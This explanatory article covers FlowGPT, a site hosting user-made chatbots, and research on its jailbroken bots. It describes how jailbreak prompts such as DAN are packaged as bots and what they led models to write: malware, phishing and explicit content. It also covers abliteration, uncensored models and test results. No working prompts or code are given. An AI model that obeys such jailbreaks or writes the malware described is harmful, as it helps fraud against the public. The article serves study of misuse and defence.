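# FlowGPT and the jailbroken and malicious chatbots it hosted

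## What FlowGPT is and how its chatbots are made

FlowGPT is a website where people publish prompts and chatbots for others to use. Jay Dang and Lifan Wang founded it in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. A prompt is text that steers a language model's answer. A chatbot, or bot, consists of a creator's standing instructions, a language model the creator picked, and a public page where visitors can talk to it. Most of the well-known models on the site belong to other companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The bots range from résumé editors to fictional companions. Some creators wrote bots to get round the models' safety rules. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University (2024) found 73 bots on the site that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages.

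In early 2024 the site worked much like an app store. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding* (2024), visitors could search for bots or filter them by category, rate them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, share conversations as links, and send donations to bots' creators. FlowGPT also published each bot's usage count, creation date and underlying model. Poe, a similar service from Quora, gave no creation dates, so Lin and colleagues could chart the growth of malicious bots only on FlowGPT.

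Users can chat for free, but FlowGPT also sells two membership tiers, Plus and Ultra. According to Wombatech's *FlowGPT Review*, these include an allowance of "Flux", the site's own credits, and quotas for chatting with featured models. The catalogue highlights trending and highly rated bots, which makes popular bots easier to find.

### From a creator's instructions to an answer

FlowGPT began as more of a place to share prompts that people had found useful in ChatGPT. An undated FlowGPT guide, *How to Create a New Prompt*, asks creators to install a browser extension called ShareGPT, then open a "Create" tab and fill in a name, a tagline and a category. Its example is a prompt called "Resume Editing". By 2024, creators could build a working bot on the site by filling in a form, without writing code.

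To make a hypothetical bot called Leftover Cook, a creator enters the name and a one-line description, then writes standing instructions in ordinary English: the bot is a patient home cook, the visitor will list what is in the fridge, and each answer should offer one dish in at most eight steps. The creator then chooses a backend model, the language model that will write the bot's answers, from a list. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the period, would be enough for this bot. The last step is to publish it.

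A visitor opens the page and types "half a cabbage, two eggs, some rice". The site's software adds the creator's instructions to this message and sends both to OpenAI through an API, which lets one company's program use another company's model. OpenAI's computers run the model on the combined text and return a recipe, which the site displays under the name Leftover Cook. If the visitor then writes "no eggs after all", the software sends the instructions again along with the conversation so far, because the model keeps no memory between requests.

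FlowGPT's help page describes four steps: a user creates a prompt, the user shares it, others find it, and the model answers. The page doesn't explain how the prompt is combined with a visitor's message. Poe explains in *Prompt Bots*, a guide for creators on its own platform, that it passes the creator's prompt to the underlying model "as a system message". A system message holds standing instructions from whoever built the application, separate from what the user types, and developers generally train chat models to give it considerable weight. Poe's example is a CatBot that tries to answer questions but is easily distracted. Whether FlowGPT used a system message for every model or simply put the instructions ahead of the visitor's first message, the model would process them before anything from the visitor.

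Lin and colleagues compare two ways to turn a general-purpose model into a specialised application. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a large set of labelled examples and takes additional data and computing. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and supply a prompt, as the creator of Leftover Cook did. The creator has not trained a model, and does not rent a server or need an OpenAI account. The bot differs from others on GPT-3.5 only in its prompt, which is a paragraph of text.

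### Where a jailbreak fits

Companies such as OpenAI train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malicious code or help with fraud. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly on human feedback and on the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weak points. It also offers a separate moderation tool that checks text for prohibited content. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model ignore its safety rules. People were typing jailbreaks into ChatGPT before FlowGPT had a catalogue of them.

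To make a jailbroken bot on FlowGPT, a creator pastes the jailbreak into the same field that held the home cook's instructions, picks a model from the same list and presses the same button. The software then joins the jailbreak to every visitor's message, just as it did with the cooking instructions. Only a person or a filter that reads the text could tell the two bots apart. For their study, Lin and colleagues assumed an offender with the abilities of an ordinary user and no special access to any commercial model. If anything, that assumption overstates how hard it is to make a bot of this kind.

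When a jailbreak is published as a chatbot, only the creator has to know how it works. Somebody who wants to jailbreak ChatGPT directly must find a suitable text, try it, and look for another when OpenAI's next update breaks it. With a bot, the creator does this once and can repair the wording later for everyone, so visitors only have to type a request. Some creators left their instructions visible on the page, where anyone could copy them, and some hid them. Poe's *How to create a prompt bot* presents that choice as an ordinary setting.

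A jailbreak can weaken a model's refusals, but it doesn't make the model more capable. A jailbroken GPT-3.5 writes code about as well as the ordinary version. The model's owner may also still filter prompts or responses. Bots' advertising tends to omit these limits, and a page that promises unrestricted answers doesn't prove that the bot gives them, so the Indiana researchers had to test the bots rather than just count them.

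A creator could also avoid having to bypass safety rules by choosing an uncensored model, one released without training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Such models exist because some developers, including Meta, publish their models for anyone to download and alter. Lin and colleagues cite as examples Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a variant of Meta's Llama 2, and Pygmalion-13B. FlowGPT offered Pygmalion in its own menu of models. When a bot uses a downloadable model, the hosting site or a firm it pays can run the model without involving the original developer, who then can't see or block the requests.

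### The company, from FlowGPT to Kaon AI

Dang was a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, and had already taken one AI start-up through the university's SkyDeck accelerator when he began FlowGPT. In *About me*, he says he left Berkeley in 2023 and lists two early investments, $2.2 million when the site had 1.5 million monthly users and $10 million when it had 3 million. Some accounts date the launch to January 2023 and others to February. The company says January, and creation dates on the site support this, since the earliest account that the Indiana researchers traced to the owner of a malicious bot was created that month.

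FlowGPT (2024) announced its $10 million funding round on 26 February 2024. Goodwater Capital, a consumer technology venture firm, led the round, and DCM, an earlier backer, joined. By then users had made more than 100,000 applications in about thirteen months, on models that included ChatGPT, Google's PaLM and Pygmalion. Goodwater's partner Coddy Johnson praised the "flexibility and freedom" that creators had in choosing their models. That freedom also let them choose Pygmalion from the same menu as GPT-3.5. Press coverage of the round already included complaints about weak moderation.

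FlowGPT cited "millions of users monthly" in its announcement, which is consistent with a count of about 4.2 million visits in June 2024. Some academic writing on the site gives "millions of daily visitors", but the June count works out to only about 140,000 visits a day. For mid-2026 there is only a weak estimate, from the software directory ToolMage's *FlowGPT Alternatives*, of 2.2 million monthly visits and falling. The site seems to be past its peak, although the 2024 and 2026 figures may rest on different methods.

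FlowGPT now belongs to Kaon AI, which Dang runs as chief executive, with Wang as chief operating officer and Alex Xi as chief technology officer. Kaon AI's main product is Emochi, an app for chatting with fictional characters. In a July 2026 press release, *Where Deep Computer Science Meets Mainstream Culture*, the company reported that more than two million people use Emochi each day, spending an average of 150 minutes in it, and named FlowGPT among its other products. Emochi grew out of FlowGPT. AppGoblin's *Emochi*, an entry in a database of mobile apps, lists FlowGPT as the developer, January 2024 as the first release and com.flow.mobile as the Android app's internal name, which suggests that Emochi is the "Flow" app the company was promoting at the time of its $10 million round.

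Kaon's new funding totalled $60 million. GamesBeat's *Kaon AI raises $60M for GenAI entertainment* says the money came from "multiple funding rounds" and puts annual recurring revenue at $45 million, whereas PYMNTS's *Kaon Uses AI to Build a Different Video Story for Every Viewer* describes it as a single Series B. Unlike a library of prompts, the system Dang described to PYMNTS is meant to learn from people's behaviour, because Dang said they want to be surprised but struggle to describe the surprise in a prompt.

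In 2023, a bot on GPT-3.5 relied on OpenAI for every answer, and OpenAI could in principle refuse to provide one. Kaon AI now says in a press release that it controls its products from end to end, including the systems that run the models, which use more than a thousand graphics processors at partner firms. The release does not give separate figures for Emochi and FlowGPT. This change matters for safety because OpenAI can no longer refuse requests to any bot that runs on Kaon AI's systems.

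FlowGPT has also changed how it presents itself to visitors. Enterprise DNA's *FlowGPT* (2026), a directory entry from June 2026, appears to reproduce the site's current description, which offers more than a million characters and bots, AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and "uncencored [sic] chat". Here, "uncensored" is mainly used to promote romantic and sexual role-play, and it does not establish that the underlying model is uncensored in the technical sense.

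### What "WormGPT-style" means

Journalists and bot creators have used the name WormGPT just as loosely, for almost any chatbot that promises help with crime. The original was a language-model application for cybercrime that its vendor sold through underground forums. It appeared in July 2023 and cost €109 a month, payable in cryptocurrency. Its advertised uses included writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages.

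Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions are public, so Lin and colleagues could add up what two of the vendor's wallets received. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the wallets received $28,325, of which $26,783 was in Bitcoin. The researchers checked the payments against the service's prices and judged them genuine. The total is good evidence that the name could attract money in a short time. It is much weaker evidence of how many people used the product, because the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged nearly $1,000, several times the monthly fee, while the 57 Ethereum payments averaged about $27, well below it.

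It is unclear whether WormGPT's buyers received a working copy. The Indiana researchers paid for it but never received the access that its website promised to email automatically once the payment cleared. The same happened with two rivals, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and several forum users reported similar experiences with WormGPT. The vendor later announced that the project was closing, citing press attention, but the storefront was still online in June 2024. Without a working copy, the researchers could not examine which model WormGPT ran on or how good its output was, so their study has only the seller's claims as evidence that it was a model specially built for crime.

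When the researchers did obtain a paid service, they often found evidence of an existing model with a jailbreak prompt. XXXGPT, which cost $90 a month, was GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak prompt, and its vendor kept a demo on Poe. EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, sent requests that listed OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in one field and a jailbreak in another, but the researchers could not confirm from this alone which model was answering.

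Bots on FlowGPT that borrowed WormGPT's name or made similar claims were usually built from a prompt and a stock model that millions of people were using for other things. Visitors could try them without sending anyone cryptocurrency. Across all the public malicious bots in the study, meaning those openly available on FlowGPT or Poe, the pages listed only five backend models: two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and Pygmalion-13B.

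## The 73 chatbots that wrote malware and phishing

The figure of 73 malicious bots on FlowGPT dates from 2023 and depends on how Lin and colleagues searched. They started from underground advertisements for paid malicious services such as WormGPT and used GPT-4 to extract 73 search terms from them (the match with the number of bots is a coincidence). FlowGPT's search returned 174 bots for these terms, and Poe's returned 575.

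### How 174 search results became 73 bots

An NSFW text classifier then checked each bot's title, description and welcome message, along with its prompt if the creator had left that visible. It flagged 154 of the 174 FlowGPT bots as suspicious. This was an odd tool for finding malware, because NSFW ("not safe for work") refers to sexual or violent material. The classifier could flag a flirtatious role-play bot and miss a page that offered malware in dry technical language. It removed only 20 bots, and the later tests excluded more. The count of 73 leaves out any malicious bots among those 20, and any whose pages matched none of the search terms.

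The researchers tested the bots with 45 requests taken from screenshots in the paid services' advertisements. Thirty-five asked for malicious code, five for phishing emails, which impersonate someone trustworthy to obtain passwords or money, and five for web pages with the same purpose. The researchers put each request to a bot three times and required only one usable answer. Code had to compile, meaning standard software could turn it into a program that runs. Emails had to be readable, and pages had to load in a browser.

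On FlowGPT, 73 bots passed. Of these, 71 wrote malicious code, 26 wrote phishing emails and 14 made phishing pages.

This rule is easy to meet. The researchers collected 26,730 answers from the bots on both sites, or 135 per bot, and as they worded the rule, a single usable answer among those would qualify a bot. That is reasonable for testing whether a bot can be made to help at all, since a visitor can also ask again, but it doesn't show that the bot helps reliably.

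On Poe, 125 bots passed, which was 22% of the search results, compared with 42% on FlowGPT. These percentages don't measure how common such bots were on either site as a whole, because the search terms came from advertisements for crime.

Of the 198 bots on the two sites, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 14 on Claude-instant, six on GPT-4 and two on Claude 2. The other two, both on FlowGPT, ran on Pygmalion-13B, an uncensored model. Nearly all the bots therefore had to get round a model's safety training. Lin and colleagues suggest that creators favoured GPT-3.5 because it had no query limit and more jailbreaks existed for it. Of the 73 FlowGPT bots, 52 displayed their jailbreak text to anyone who opened the page.

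In a later survey, *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024), Hou, Zhao and Wang classed 13,562 of the 24,983 FlowGPT bots whose instructions they could read, or 54%, as having "malicious intent". They scored the text and matched it against a list of toxic words. Most of the matches were sexual, violent or profane, and the most frequent included "love", "fight" and "power", so the 54% figure mostly reflects how much adult role-play FlowGPT hosted. They then searched the flagged bots on six sites for signs of cybercrime and disinformation, tested the ones they found, and identified 616 that could carry out a harmful task. Malware accounted for 198 of these and phishing for 28.

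Hou and colleagues also found bots that a search of descriptions could easily miss. One FlowGPT creator advertised a bot as "the most secure AI source", although its instructions contained complete code for spreading viruses.

### What the usage figures count

The 73 malicious bots had a mean of 10,603 uses by FlowGPT's own counts, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary bots that the researchers picked by hand from the site's main page. Lin and colleagues took this as a sign of the "alarming extent of LLM misuse". The counts show that people wanted these bots, but not how many users wanted help with a crime.

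A few very popular bots can greatly raise a mean. The 73 bots had about 774,000 uses in total. If one bot had accounted for 500,000 of those, the other 72 would have averaged about 3,800, slightly below the ordinary bots. The paper reports only the mean, so it is unclear how much a few popular bots raised it. The comparison also does not adjust for age, although a bot from February 2023, when the first of the 73 appeared, had more time to accumulate uses than one from September.

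A bigger problem is that a general jailbreak counts as a malicious bot. A bot written to answer anything will probably write malware when a researcher asks for it, which puts the bot on the list with its whole usage count. Most of its visitors may have wanted swearing, sexual stories or the fun of making a chatbot misbehave. The researchers saw the answers to their own requests but not what other users asked.

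Frank McKenna, who writes the blog Frank on Fraud, describes the same mixture in *FlowGPT – Is This The Next Telegram But For Fraud AI?*, an undated account of browsing the site. Some bots advertised fraud in their names, such as Code Fraudster and FraudCode, which was advertised as 10,000 times more intelligent than ChatGPT. Another bot helped students disguise AI-written term papers. Anarchy, which McKenna calls one of the most popular bots on the site, was a general jailbroken assistant.

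McKenna asked Anarchy for a phishing text message, an email posing as a bank's fraud department, and a keylogger (a program that secretly records what someone types). Anarchy supplied code for the keylogger with a note that it was for educational purposes only. DarkGPT first refused to explain how to create a synthetic identity, a fake person assembled partly from real details, but then switched to its jailbroken character in the same answer and gave generic advice. At other times the bots refused outright. Most of their pages told visitors to regenerate the answer when this happened, which worked for McKenna a couple of times.

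McKenna is not a programmer and did not test whether the code worked. He judged that the output was not technically advanced and that the emails were "maybe" believable.

### How good the output was

Lin and colleagues measured quality in stages. For code, they recorded the share of answers that contained code in the expected format, the share that also compiled, and the share that then evaded detection by VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. Emails had to score as easy to read on a standard formula and then get past the spam filter OOPSpam. Web pages had to work in a browser and evade detection by VirusTotal. Each score is a percentage of all answers, so a refusal counts as a failure.

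For every 100 requests for malicious code, an average FlowGPT bot returns code about 45 times. The code compiles about 30 times, and about 29 times it also escapes detection. The same three figures are 35, 22 and 19 for BadGPT, which costs $120 a month, and 14, 5 and 5 for XXXGPT, which costs $90 a month. EscapeGPT, the cheapest of the three paid services at about $65 a month, has by far the highest figures, at 78, 67 and 67.

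| | Price | Code passing every check | Emails passing every check | Pages passing every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT bots (mean of 73) | free | 29% | 4% | 20% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 once | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | 52% | 67% | 13% |

The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. A free bot was often a better source of code than a subscription, though the comparison is somewhat biased toward FlowGPT because the list of 73 included only bots that had produced something usable. The paid scores are also rough because they rest on 21 coding requests, each made three times, so XXXGPT's 5% is three answers out of 63. The FlowGPT bots' code scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so some did much better than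 the 29% average, and visitors could try another bot for free.

BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and EscapeGPT almost certainly did too. The researchers trained a classifier to identify models from their answers, and it attributed EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5. In tests on answers of known origin, 87% of its attributions were right. Since all three apparently used the same model, the gap between 5% and 67% probably comes from the wording of their jailbreaks or from their settings. Buyers could have found working jailbreaks for free. Of 744 that were already public, 96 still worked on GPT-3.5 when the researchers tried them, and one of these produced code identical to a paid service's except for the comments.

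An uncensored model could also outperform a more capable one by refusing less often. When the researchers tested Pygmalion-13B directly, 47% of its code answers compiled and escaped detection, well above the average for FlowGPT's bots, but it produced no working phishing pages.

The FlowGPT bots were much weaker at phishing. Only 37% of their answers to email requests had the form of an email, 21% were also easy to read, and 4% met both conditions and got past the spam filter. Their emails contained about ten words each that the filter associated with spam, compared with three for WolfGPT, the best of the paid services. WolfGPT's emails were also very short, at about 67 words, which left less for the filter to catch.

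When asked for phishing pages, the bots refused on ethical grounds in 48% of their answers and without giving a reason in some others. The models' safety training was therefore still blocking a large share of requests, even on bots whose jailbreaks had already worked at least once.

The tests behind these scores show only that the code compiled and that scanners missed it, and a harmless program would pass both. They don't measure sophistication, although Iyer (2024), in *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, a summary for Tech Policy Press, described the code from EscapeGPT and DarkGPT as the most sophisticated. To check whether the code was malicious, two security professionals read 30 of the successful samples, half from paid services and half from public bots. Four were harmless, and the rest included programs for deleting files and stealing browser cookies, which can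 let an attacker into someone's accounts.

### How much harm the output could do

Lin and colleagues also tested whether nine paid services could write working exploits, programs that take advantage of a particular flaw. They requested exploits for two publicly documented flaws in VICIdial, an open-source call-centre system. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled, but none of these worked when the researchers ran them against their own copy of VICIdial. Only five contained the right kind of attack. Most of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded the web page about it.

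The results were slightly better on WebGoat, a deliberately vulnerable training program. The researchers tried 39 exploits there, including some written for another flaw, and seven succeeded. The services could reproduce textbook attacks but could not adapt them to a particular target. The researchers did not run this test on FlowGPT's bots, but most of those also used GPT-3.5, so there is little reason to expect better results from them.

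To test whether the phishing would fool people, the researchers recruited American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept 83 valid responses. Each participant saw nine emails and nine websites. Some were genuine, some were phishing from the malicious bots and services, and some were ordinary phishing from before GPT-3.5's release. Participants identified 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of the ordinary ones. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%.

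The AI-written emails relied more on urgency, a familiar phishing tactic. About 77% of them pressed the reader to act urgently, for instance by verifying an account or resetting a password, compared with 30% of ordinary phishing emails. The ordinary emails more often invited the reader to call a number or open an attached invoice.

The participants were generally suspicious, and mistook nearly four in ten genuine emails for phishing. The study also left out senders' addresses and web addresses, which people often use to spot a fake. The gap between AI-written and ordinary phishing is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. Participants trusted or were unsure about roughly one in five of the AI-written phishing emails, so these emails could still be useful to a criminal who can send thousands of them, even though they were easier to spot.

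The researchers then looked for the paid services' output in real attacks and found no match. This is weak evidence that nobody used it in attacks. For malware, they checked whether VirusTotal had already received an identical file, but changing one character would defeat that check. For phishing, they compared the services' output with 36,343 real web pages but only 71 real emails. They did not search for output from FlowGPT's bots.

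### How criminals get access to models now

Many criminals now do without a site like FlowGPT by downloading an uncensored model and running it themselves. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing downloadable models. About three-quarters were copies of other models, compressed to run on less powerful computers. Experienced users on underground forums were posting instructions and scripts for building a free, private substitute for WormGPT.

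The makers of some of these models started with ordinary safety-trained models and used "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity behind a model's refusals and removes it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports that models altered this way answered 68% of harmful requests in tests, compared with 13% for the originals.

As with FlowGPT, popularity is a poor indicator of criminal use. Mistral-7B, the most downloaded model on the list with more than 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose model released without moderation. Of 52 websites the researchers found running on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual or violent role-play and only ten offered help with hacking or malicious code.

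Other criminals still reach models through a middleman. Frank on Fraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT* describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that gives scammers free access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its channel has more than 81,000 members. FlowGPT's arrangement in 2023 was similar, but this bot is explicitly aimed at fraud. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) also found companies advertising AI tools to scam operations on Telegram. Paid services have become less secretive as well. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* reports that the developer of Xanthorox, an AI platform for crime, has a public YouTube channel and sells access through the chat app Discord.

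*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a November post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks let a model run hacking tools, read the results and choose the next step. Security teams originally built them to test their own defences. The resellers provide unauthorised access to commercial models, so an attacker can use one without dealing with the company that owns it.

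The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. Attackers mainly gain speed, persistence and lower cost.

Anthropic studied people who misused its models and found that people no longer need to be highly skilled hackers to carry out every stage of an attack. Controlling access to the leading commercial models achieves less than it once might have. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare in June that freely downloadable models had caught up with them, and that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities out of criminals' hands.

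Almost none of the 2023 quality scores apply to these models. The scores are for GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries. In January 2024, OpenAI withdrew two of those models, which WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had used. The tests also judged each answer as the model first wrote it. A current model working inside a framework can run its code, read the error message and try again, so the share of code that compiles at the first attempt is a poor guide to what an attacker ends up with.

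The exploit results are even more outdated. In 2023, none of the 22 programs could exploit a flaw that was already public. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026, telling organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no planted flaw for them to find.

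## "Do anything now" and sexual chatbots

Anarchy, the popular FlowGPT bot that wrote a keylogger for Frank McKenna, shares its name with a family of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord. An older family, the best known, asks ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character to whom OpenAI's rules don't apply. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest DAN prompt they could find to a Reddit forum for sharing prompts, where it appeared on 8 January 2023 (*Do Anything Now*). Variants appeared on other forums about a month later.

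The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly in three Reddit forums, on six Discord servers and on three prompt-collection websites. Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. From September 2023, the websites supplied about 75% of the jailbreak prompts in the collection. These came from FlowGPT, because the collection has no prompts from the other two sites, AIPRM and JailbreakChat, after June. The 75% figure depends on which forums the researchers chose to follow.

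Shen and colleagues observed that by then people were releasing jailbreaks packaged with models as a service, and using the forums more for promotion. Two of the 11 largest families of jailbreaks appeared only on FlowGPT. Most contributors seem to have been amateurs, since 79% of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. The researchers reported their concerns to FlowGPT's security team, which was investigating when they wrote the paper.

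The forums remained active. One of the three on Reddit, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, had about 13,500 members in 2023 and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) still found new attacks posted on Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X that year. It did not monitor prompt-collection sites, so it can't show whether FlowGPT kept its lead.

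### 376 popular bots with an NSFW label

People wanted models without rules for reasons other than crime. *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied FlowGPT bots labelled NSFW. Because the site personalised its search results, the researchers used two new accounts and two that had spent more than a month following and chatting with NSFW bots. On 22 May 2024 they searched for "NSFW" with all four accounts and merged the results, which gave them 950 bots.

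They then removed every bot with fewer than 1,000 conversations, a broken link, a non-English description, or no NSFW tag. This left 376 bots by 190 creators, with a mean of 70,343 conversations per bot. That is nearly seven times the mean usage of the bots that wrote malware and phishing content, but the 1,000-conversation minimum raises this figure, and the site may not count "uses" and "conversations" the same way.

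Role-play characters accounted for 279 of the 376 bots. Another 63 wrote stories to order, and some of these acted as game master in text adventures. The rest were image generators and do-anything-now bots, but the paper gives conflicting counts for them. Its overview lists 21 image generators and 15 do-anything-now bots, while the passages on each type reverse those numbers. The overview is probably wrong, because a later passage on the bots' pictures also counts 15 image generators.

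About four in ten of the role-play characters came from fantasy or from subcultures such as anime and gaming fandom. Others played teachers, nurses, partners, relatives or neighbours, and 25 had little identity beyond sexual availability or submission. The researchers asked each character what it and the user could do together. Of the 279 characters, 107 suggested ordinary activities or adventures, such as swimming or watching a film, 92 flirted, 69 proposed something openly sexual, and the other 11 were cold or hostile. A visitor could therefore open a bot labelled NSFW and find nothing explicit until they asked for it.

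Some bots advertised sexual content more directly through their avatars. Google's image checker rated 20% of the avatars as likely or very likely to be adult material, and Microsoft's put 14% in its two highest categories for sexual content.

### What do-anything-now bots offered

The do-anything-now bots promised sexual material of any kind, controversial advice, new jailbreak prompts, malicious code and instructions for making drugs. One invited visitors to ask their "darkest questions". Chats users had published on its page included tips on picking up women, instructions for a giant nuclear bomb and advice on breaking into websites.

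These promises are weak evidence of what the bots could do. Li and colleagues could not see the creators' prompts, so they sorted the bots by name, description and greeting, and they did not test whether the answers worked. Another do-anything-now bot did not refuse when a user asked how to make a bomb, but its answer was of no practical use, since one step was to obtain a massive amount of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

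Jailbreaks also had to be updated to keep working. Shen and colleagues tried 55 of them on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, and 71% now succeeded in less than one in ten attempts. Rewording the most effective prompts restored much of their success.

### What 307 published chats contained

FlowGPT let users publish their conversations on a bot's page. Li and colleagues found 307 such chats across 160 of the 376 bots. They read a random 90 themselves, then had two automated raters check all 307. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they gave written definitions of sexual, violent and insulting content. The other was Google's SafeSearch, a standard content filter.

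For each chat, the researchers combined the user's messages into one text and the bot's answers into another, and each rater judged each text as a whole. One explicit passage could therefore be enough to mark a long conversation as sexual. The percentages are shares of chats and do not measure how much of each chat was explicit.

| Content found | Researchers (90 chats) | GPT-4o-mini (307 chats) | Google (307 chats) |
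|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual, in bot's answers | 54% | 64% | 44% |
| Sexual, in user's messages | 38% | 47% | 39% |
| Violent, in bot's answers | 7% | 19% | 5% |
| Violent, in user's messages | 10% | 21% | 14% |
| Insulting, in bot's answers | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Insulting, in user's messages | 19% | 12% | 12% |

The raters differ by 20 percentage points on how often the bots' answers contained sexual content. The researchers' own reading falls halfway between them, so about half is a reasonable estimate. The coding also recorded a few cases of sexual material about minors.

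In 23% of chats, GPT-4o-mini flagged sexual content in the bot's answers but none in the user's messages. Google flagged the same pattern in 17%. Li and colleagues conclude that some bots push sexual content whatever the user intends. That is plausible, since a quarter of the role-play characters proposed sex when asked a neutral question.

The exact share is less certain. GPT-4o-mini's labels for which users' messages were sexual agreed only moderately with those of human readers, and when it missed a request, it could wrongly count the bot's reply as unprompted. Joining the messages also hid their order, so a user who agreed to a bot's suggestion may look like one who never wanted it. Everyone in the sample had opened a bot labeled NSFW, and some presumably expected sexual replies.

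GPT-4o-mini's figure of 19% for violence in the bots' answers deserves little trust. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Two people who read the same answers scored 0.84 on violence, so they had little trouble recognising it. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them was only 0.24 on violence, compared with 0.69 on sexual content.

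Google's 5% is closer to the researchers' 7%, but the paper gives no agreement score for Google's filter, and the 7% rests on six chats. Having so few violent examples also makes the score of 0.24 imprecise. GPT-4o-mini did better on violence in users' messages, with a score of 0.78. GPT-4o-mini, Google's filter and the researchers all found violence more often in users' messages than in the bots' answers.

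Much of this violence was part of a story. Users described beating, torturing or killing characters, and some asked image generators to depict killings. Characters whose creators had presented them as slaves or victims particularly attracted abuse.

Only about 39 chats were with do-anything-now bots, but they give a glimpse of what ordinary visitors asked a general jailbreak to do, which the tests for malware and phishing could not. GPT-4o-mini found sexual content in the user's messages in 15% of these chats, compared with 52% for role-play characters. It found violent content in four chats (10%), of which two were about making bombs, one was about physically harming someone, and one was about an attack over the internet.

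At least 29 of the 39 users therefore asked for nothing that the rater considered sexual or violent. Their requests could still have been harmful, because a request for malware or a drug recipe might not count as either. The result suggests that people came to do-anything-now bots for more than sexual role-play.

### Who is missing from the sample

The 376 bots had about 26.4 million conversations in total, so the 307 published chats represent roughly one in 86,000. Users chose which chats to publish, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone might keep an embarrassing conversation private, or publish it to show that the bot would say such things.

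Studies of other sites have the same problem. *Me and My Bot* (2026), which examined Reddit communities for users of AI companions, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with the bots. Some of those communities ban explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss sex with strangers, so the paper treats the figure only as a measure of what users choose to write about. Comparing it with FlowGPT's 64% therefore doesn't show that FlowGPT's users were eight times as interested in sex.

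The choice of bots also limits the findings. Li and colleagues chose 376 popular bots whose creators had labelled them NSFW, equal to about 1% of the 34,345 FlowGPT bots that Hou and colleagues collected for their 2024 survey. The sample can't show how common sexual bots were on the site, what the unpopular ones were like, or how many creators left the label off. It also doesn't show who the users were or how old they were.

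### Intimacy, release and shared jailbreaks

Li and colleagues see both benefits and risks in these bots. They suggest that role-play characters give some users intimacy without the demands of a real relationship, or a chance to rewrite a favourite fictional character, as fan fiction does. Earlier research they cite found that talking to a chatbot can temporarily relieve loneliness. They also suggest that violent role-play may be a safe outlet for aggressive thoughts.

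Some studies link aggression in virtual settings to aggression outside them, while others find that expressing aggressive feelings helps people manage them. The chats in the FlowGPT study show that people sought out violent and sexual stories. But the researchers did not interview users or follow what they did afterwards, so the study can't show whether the stories helped or harmed them.

The data more directly support the concern about unwanted sexual content, even allowing for the errors in the 23% and 17% figures. The paper recommends that bots confirm a user wants explicit material before producing it, which a filter that only detects such material would not do. It also raises concerns that the characters reinforce sexual stereotypes, and that bots modelled on real people could damage those people's reputations.

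Their other main concern is that demand for sexual content encourages people to develop and share jailbreaks, and that users can learn what to ask from published chats. People can also use these jailbreaks for cybercrime, although a prompt that works for a love story may not work for malware.

Responsibility for a harmful answer is also hard to assign, since the bot's creator and the user both contribute to it. Li and colleagues leave open whether moderation should target the creator, the user or both, but warn that uneven enforcement could single out particular groups and provoke a backlash.

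## What FlowGPT's rules said and what was removed

By early 2024 FlowGPT had Community Guidelines, a way for visitors to report bots that broke them, and a switch for filtering out "sensitive content". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, mentioned these in an undated article that also said the site had moderation problems. The article doesn't list what the guidelines prohibited or explain what happened to creators who ignored them. The bots and prompts it described on the site included jailbreaks, apps offering malware code, dating simulators and bots that posed as health professionals.

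The health bots were a separate problem from the jailbreaks. The newspaper cited research that found ChatGPT rarely referred people to specific services when they raised subjects such as sexual abuse. A therapist bot built on the same model could have the same fault, and that fault would not cause a filter for sexual or violent material to hide the bot.

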